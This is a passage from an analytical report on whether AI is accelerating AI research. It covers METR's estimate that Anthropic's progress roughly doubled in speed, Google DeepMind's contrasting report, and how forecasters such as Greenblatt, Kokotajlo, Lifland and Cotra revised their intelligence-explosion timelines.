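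Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs cover only the range of published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

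The model never reaches full automation, so the 49 percent figure isn't directly comparable to Forethought's 58 percent. It also leaves out compute for experiments, the input on which Whitfill and Wu's two results differ. Adding a limit on experimental compute could only make an explosion harder.

### How much of the gap this reproduces

Among forecasts of acceleration after full automation, differences in returns to research (r) are enough to reproduce the whole gap between the AI Futures Project's 38 percent and Forethought's 58 percent. Among forecasts of very large gains within a year, a compute bottleneck can reproduce the gap between Forethought's estimate and Ho's. If Ho's threshold equals about three years of progress, as his own view of recent software progress implies, a 74 percent credence in a binding bottleneck would lower Forethought's 57 percent to his 15 percent. If the threshold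 equals five years, as Forethought would count it, a lower credence would be enough.

These inputs reproduce much less of the gap between estimates with deadlines, which also depend on when AI can do the research.

Two forecasters can also reach the same number for different reasons. In the table of bottlenecks, 27 percent appears twice, once for someone who thinks returns are poor and isn't worried about a further compute limit, and once for someone who thinks returns are excellent but expects chips to run short. New evidence that small experiments are a reliable guide to large models would sharply raise the second person's estimate but barely change the first person's.

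## What speed-ups measured inside AI companies show

Since October 2025, Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast as it did in the previous year and a half, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributed most of the change to AI. A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. Because people still take part in the research at both companies and computing power is still growing, the findings are better evidence about how soon AI could take over the research than about whether progress would then keep accelerating.

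### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

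The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared growth in the score since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Some of the newest data come from unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 times in an earlier document, before these models were added (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

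| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it comes from a single method, and other reasonable methods give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

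The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly specified work could be slower. AP (2026) left out this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80 percent figure is right, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without the extra help from AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

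Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

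Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

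### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, concludes that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some parts of the research but people remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

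In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

That meaning requires much less than a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind Cunningham and colleagues' model of the loop complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some, including Patel, mean any feedback in which AI helps make better AI. Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Clark and Favaro reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. Kavukcuoglu's remark fits the first meaning.

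The remark and the October report can therefore both be right. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without having sped them up. Something may also have changed at the lab between October and late November, but an interview without measurements is weak evidence of that. More frequent releases do not show faster progress either, since a company can release a year's improvement as one model or four.

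The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to interpret because the companies use different indexes and Google DeepMind's conclusion depends on what it counts as "significant". Anthropic may get more out of AI, but METR's lowest estimate for it, 1.1 times, would probably also count as no significant acceleration. METR's result is stronger evidence about Anthropic than Google DeepMind's is about itself, because METR's staff came from outside the company they assessed. But METR's result covers only one company, which is not typical and was not chosen at random.

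### More output per researcher

Other measurements inside companies give larger numbers, but they measure activity or output instead of progress.

| Company | Measurement | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running time of coding agents, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday |
| Anthropic | Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Effective output of a researcher, inferred from the code | More than 2 times |
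| Anthropic | Growth in benchmark index | 1.9 times |

The third row comes from Kwa (2026). Kwa, a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The assumption about the value of a line matters a great deal, because AI could be writing longer programs to do the same job.

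Even if Kwa is right, doubling what each researcher gets done doesn't make the company's models improve twice as fast, because researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for chips, and the next improvement may be harder to find. OpenAI's figure is an even less direct measure of progress, since it measures how long agents ran. OpenAI also pointed out that its compute had grown over the same period and that its research still depended on human steering.

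*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of its gains. These early results cover a single technique, so they are weak evidence of how often AI could match a more ordinary paper. They are consistent with AI having made research at Anthropic faster while people still supply many of the important ideas.

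### A faster pace is not yet a loop

A one-off improvement in tools can permanently double the pace of research without starting a feedback loop that sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips.

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so very different histories could produce it. In the table, the earlier pace is 1.

| How the pace changed | Pace at the end of the year | Average pace in the next year, if the pattern continues |
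|---|---|---|
| Jumped to 1.9 at the start, then stayed there | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rose by the same amount each month | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Rose by the same percentage each month | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The first history shows no sign of a loop. The others could result from a loop, or from a company that kept adding chips and moving more of its work to AI. METR's view that AI explains more of the acceleration now than in late 2025 and the higher estimate when the newest internal models are included both count somewhat against a single jump. But neither is precise enough to distinguish between the last two rows.

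Part of the present pace also comes from growing hardware. Suppose, as Forethought does, that hardware and software used to contribute equally to AI progress, and that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If hardware is still growing at its old rate, software at Anthropic must now be improving 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If hardware stopped growing, that software progress would produce only 1.4 times the old overall pace, and it would probably slow as researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

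Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a productivity gain of at least 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch index, gives a more direct test. If AI's contribution at Anthropic is a 1.6-fold gain in productivity, the company would meet that threshold only if the gain came from a rise of about 3.4 points or less:

ln(1.6) / ln(1.15) ≈ 0.470 / 0.140 ≈ 3.4

A larger rise would mean a weaker loop. The limit is higher if some of the extra research effort is wasted on duplicated work, because the same speed-up then requires a larger gain in productivity. With λ at Forethought's value of 0.6, the limit would be about 5.6 points. This test is rough because it treats METR's guess about AI's share as a measurement and leaves out changes in staff and compute.

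The two economists consider the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model. Measuring it would require companies to report, for each new model, how much faster research became and how much staff and compute grew over the same period. Their paper includes a "wish list" of such facts. They describe the values they use as "very loose" and a first draft.

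### How many improvements it takes to see acceleration

Even with perfect records, researchers might not detect a feedback loop quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats software progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same if progress is steady and gets shorter if r is above 1, but a few quick discoveries could also be luck.

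They calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell the two cases apart:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h)

h is the size of each improvement, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. The difference λ − β sets how sharply progress accelerates. It is 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' example, while Forethought's central values give an equivalent of 0.05 after allowing for fixed compute. The formula is approximate and works best when each improvement speeds things up only slightly.

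| Size of each improvement | Number needed at 0.39 | Total gain in software by then | Number needed at 0.05 | Total gain in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 4 times | 510 | 160 times |
| 10% | 29 | 16 times | 113 | about 50,000 times |
| Doubling | 8 | 256 times | 30 | about 1 billion times |

An observer needs fewer improvements to recognise an explosion if each one is larger, but has to wait longer for them. In Chan and colleagues' example, where software at first doubles every 4.5 months, the observer would need 29 improvements of 10 percent, which would take about 11 months on average. An observer who could see only doublings would need eight, which would take about 17 months. Growth in the model would become infinite only about two months later.

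In the slower case, with Forethought's central values, acceleration is so mild that detecting it would take 30 doublings, or about nine years of progress at Forethought's usual rate of tenfold a year. A real but weak feedback loop could therefore look like steady growth for years, so Google DeepMind's steady index does little to rule one out.

These numbers are also optimistic because they apply to an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting rate and exactly how sharp any acceleration would be. Real observers see only occasional models and imperfect benchmark scores. The test also covers only two possibilities, steady progress and continuous acceleration. A single jump from better coding tools fits neither and might well be mistaken for the start of a feedback loop.

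METR's result doesn't conflict with this, because noticing that the pace has roughly doubled is much easier than telling whether it will keep rising. Even if r were known exactly, the date of an explosion would be hard to predict. In the same model, if software improves by doublings, the typical error in predicting the time left stays at about 37 percent of that time, however close the explosion gets.

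### How far to move from 10 or 60 percent

Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that progress would accelerate by itself after full automation, and a proponent gives 60 percent. How far each should move depends on how much more likely these measurements are if the loop is strong than if it is weak. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the loop is strong | Sceptic, starting at 10% | Proponent, starting at 60% |
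|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 18% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 82% |

A likelihood ratio between 1.25 and 1.5 seems reasonable, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to 12 to 14 percent and the proponent's to 65 to 69 percent. The evidence favours a strong feedback loop because AI's help has produced faster progress on benchmarks as well as more code, and METR found no near-term bottleneck. But good coding tools would speed up research even if r were 0.7. Google DeepMind's report and the redactions are further reasons to choose a ratio near the lower end.

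How much a sceptic should change their estimate also depends on their reasons. Someone who thought AI help would hardly improve the models should change their estimate more, perhaps to 18 percent, while someone who expects compute to become the limit later should barely change it. For instance, Erdil and Barnett's assumptions would let research input grow about fivefold on a fixed stock of chips before extra labour stopped helping, so a doubling is well within what they would expect. Ho's 15 percent should also barely change, since it concerns a 100,000-fold gain in a year.

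Forecasts with a date should move more, because they also depend on when AI takes over the research. A sceptic might put the chance of an explosion by 2030 at 10 percent, multiplying a 25 percent chance of automation in time by a 40 percent chance that an explosion follows by then. If the sceptic raised the first figure to 40 percent because of the measurements and left the second unchanged, the total would become 16 percent. A proponent who reached 60 percent by multiplying 75 percent by 80 percent has less room to raise the estimate. Increasing the chance of timely automation to 85 percent would bring the total to 68 percent.

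## How forecasters revised after reasoning models and coding agents

After coding agents improved sharply in the winter of 2025–26, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to about 26 percent. Most revisions since early 2025 have likewise changed when forecasters expect automated research, in response to new AI systems. Forecasters changed their estimates of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating mostly because of new arguments and corrected models.

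### Reasoning models and the disappointment of 2025

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Because of them and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, Greenblatt raised his estimate of algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 3 to 4. In the corrected version of his early-2025 formula, that change alone leaves the result just below the level at which progress accelerates. He made a larger revision after Davidson's argument about smarter AI researchers, raising his probability that the loop is feasible from about 50 to about 60 percent.

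Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence shrank by about a year between November 2024 and July 2025.

By August 2025, the year's progress had made Greenblatt less confident of early automation. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking it plausible that more reinforcement learning would by then let AI complete eight-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. That jump did not happen, although progress did speed up. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

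He therefore lowered his probability of full automation before 2028. In the same post, which Redwood Research also published, he wrote that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by the start of 2028, and that most of the remaining ways to automate research by then involved a large breakthrough. The fast trend now looked more dependable, which he saw as a reason to raise the probability for 2033, but he didn't think this outweighed the absence of a jump.

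### A five-year shift in a model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model and got a much later date for the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 if task length grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The table breaks down the roughly five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031.

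| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of task length | about 1 year |
| Compute and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from AI progressing more slowly than the old inputs implied. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving software, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems.

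Lifland's forecast moved less than the model's. He had distrusted the old version of the model enough to put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, while the model's output was December 2028. His new median for the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was mid-2032.

The December release also lowered its estimate of the feedback loop's strength. Progress accelerated in the old central case, but in the new one it slows if research taste is the only thing improving. This change also came from a new method.

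### Coding agents bring the dates forward

In the 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but was describing a "powerful alien tool" two months later. Wiblin credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with most of the change. He had just finished researching a video on why AGI timelines were getting longer.

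AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder soon moved earlier:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision had several causes. Both forecasters had assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 5.5 months. After METR improved its test and measured newer models, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder needed to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both also drew on a comparison with their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's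 pace, later revised to about 75 percent.

AI Futures Project (2026) reported that the median forecasts for when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The expected gap between coding automation and that milestone therefore hardly changed.

Greenblatt raised his estimate from 15 to 26 percent on similar evidence. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the tasks needed few new ideas and could be checked easily and cheaply. The actual ratio seemed to be about 20, which meant AI could manage such tasks even when they would take a person between a month and several years. He also expected companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026.

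Greenblatt's own experiments showed uneven gains. In two large software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because they chose poor ideas and divided their effort badly. He says in Redwood Research's account that AI's taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. This is a reason for caution about the software feedback loop, because better judgement is one of the main ways to make progress with a fixed stock of chips.

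Comparing his old 15 percent with his 30 percent for parity would overstate the change, because parity is the weaker milestone. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median.

In the spring, some forecasters still thought AI's contribution to research was modest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt thought 1.6 times was closer. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, or in one to two if an acceleration had begun.

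### August: earlier coding, slower takeoff

AI Futures Project's August update used a new measure, "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would require 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's employee surveys suggested after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date would be November 2027.

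Part of the shift since April may come from a change in the question. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing it down.

The August update also added to the loop the time needed to train a new system before a company can use better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. But a forthcoming test of research taste pushed the forecast the other way by persuading Lifland that AI's taste improves faster than he had thought. He raised his median for the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4 times.

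Those two inputs determine m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If everything else in the December model stayed the same, the new value would be:

0.248 × (2.3 / 2.1) × (ln 4 / ln 3.7) ≈ 0.288

Dividing by a β of 0.315 raises r from 0.79 to about 0.91. If r had the same spread that Forethought puts around its median, the chance that r exceeds 1 would rise from 39 to 46 percent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says Kokotajlo did not change his inputs because his rate of improvement was already 3. Combining that rate with Lifland's other inputs would put r at about 1.2, the same as Forethought's median.

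### What surprised people in November

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, surprised forecasters who had expected a much smaller effect. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. AI Futures Project later derived a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's report. Its August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much or more in November.

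The difference between 1.3 and 2 is larger than it looks because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers' labour is only one input to software, and software is only one input to AI progress. She treats labour and experimental compute as about equally important, so labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up. The table also uses Forethought's assumption that software normally provides half of AI progress.

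| Speed-up in AI progress due to AI | Speed-up in software | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times (bottom of Greenblatt's range) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.3 times (top of Greenblatt's range) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times (AI Futures Project's reading of METR) | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra first estimates a gain of 4 to 9 times for a doubling of progress, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weak support, since programmers have overestimated such gains before and METR's own estimate is very uncertain.

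In the spring, Cotra's median for parity in AI research had been early 2030. In November she called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year, but she calls this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on the acceleration compounding.

The AI Futures authors changed their forecasts more explicitly. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

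Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May made the date later, because that implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had not settled on an explanation for why their August model was so far off.

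The new forecasts imply a fast takeoff. For example, if someone gave a 70 percent chance of the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance of full white-collar automation by then, they would be giving the second about a 70 percent chance of arriving by that date if the first does. Forecasters could reach such numbers without changing their view of the feedback loop, because the model already linked early arrival with fast takeoff, and the surviving simulations usually start with better research taste.

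### Patel and Mowshowitz

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He also now believes that automated research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He gives no probability and does not hold hardware fixed.

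Besides METR's report, Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But his main reason is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that AI companies need this kind of persistent search through well-defined problems, because they care more about whether a method works than why.

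The analogy is good evidence that AI can find ideas people have missed. It is weaker evidence about progress with a fixed stock of chips, because checking a proof takes little compute and testing a training method can take a great deal. Greenblatt had made a similar distinction in the spring, when he judged that little of companies' AI research could be checked both easily and with few resources.

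Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, changed his forecasts only slightly. He thought much of the new evidence repeated what companies had already reported, including an estimate of at least 1.5 times that Anthropic had published six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. He thinks people who made large revisions should have made many of them months earlier.

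### Who changed their view of the loop

The record supports the idea that new AI systems mainly change dates, but changes to the loop are not especially rare. They have gone in both directions:

| When | Who | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt | Up, from about 50% to about 60% | Davidson's argument about smarter AI researchers |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Down, from doublings that get shorter to doublings that get longer in the central case | New way of estimating research taste |
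| February 2026 | Ho | Down, to about 15% for a 100,000-fold gain in a year; no earlier figure | Review of the evidence |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Up, through faster improvement in research taste | Test of AI systems |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Down, through a slower takeoff | Training time added to the model |
| November 2026 | Patel | Up, no probability | AI's results in mathematics, and METR's report |

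Only the last cause and the test behind Lifland's change are evidence from recent AI systems. Machine learning researchers showed the same pattern between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before reasoning models existed. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved more than a decade earlier, but their view of the argument for an explosion hardly changed.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observed in February that many people who worry little about AI risk now expect AGI within a few years. She suspects they expect a very slow takeoff, which would help explain why people who agree on dates can still disagree about the danger. However, she measures takeoff by the pace of physical technology, which depends on much more than software.

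Erdil's forecasts are the hardest to classify. In early 2025 he thought AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, and he and Barnett called a software-only singularity unlikely. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent.

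Erdil's figure has a deadline, so it is further from his old scepticism than it sounds. If he gave a 60 percent chance that AI takes over AI research early enough, his figure would imply a 17 to 33 percent chance that a singularity follows. If he gave only 30 percent, the implied chance would be 33 to 67 percent. He defined the event roughly as ten years of progress in six months. Forethought, starting from full automation, gave 18 percent for ten years of progress in one year and 12 percent for ten years in four months. Taken literally, Erdil's numbers now imply a feedback loop at least as strong as Forethought's did in 2025.
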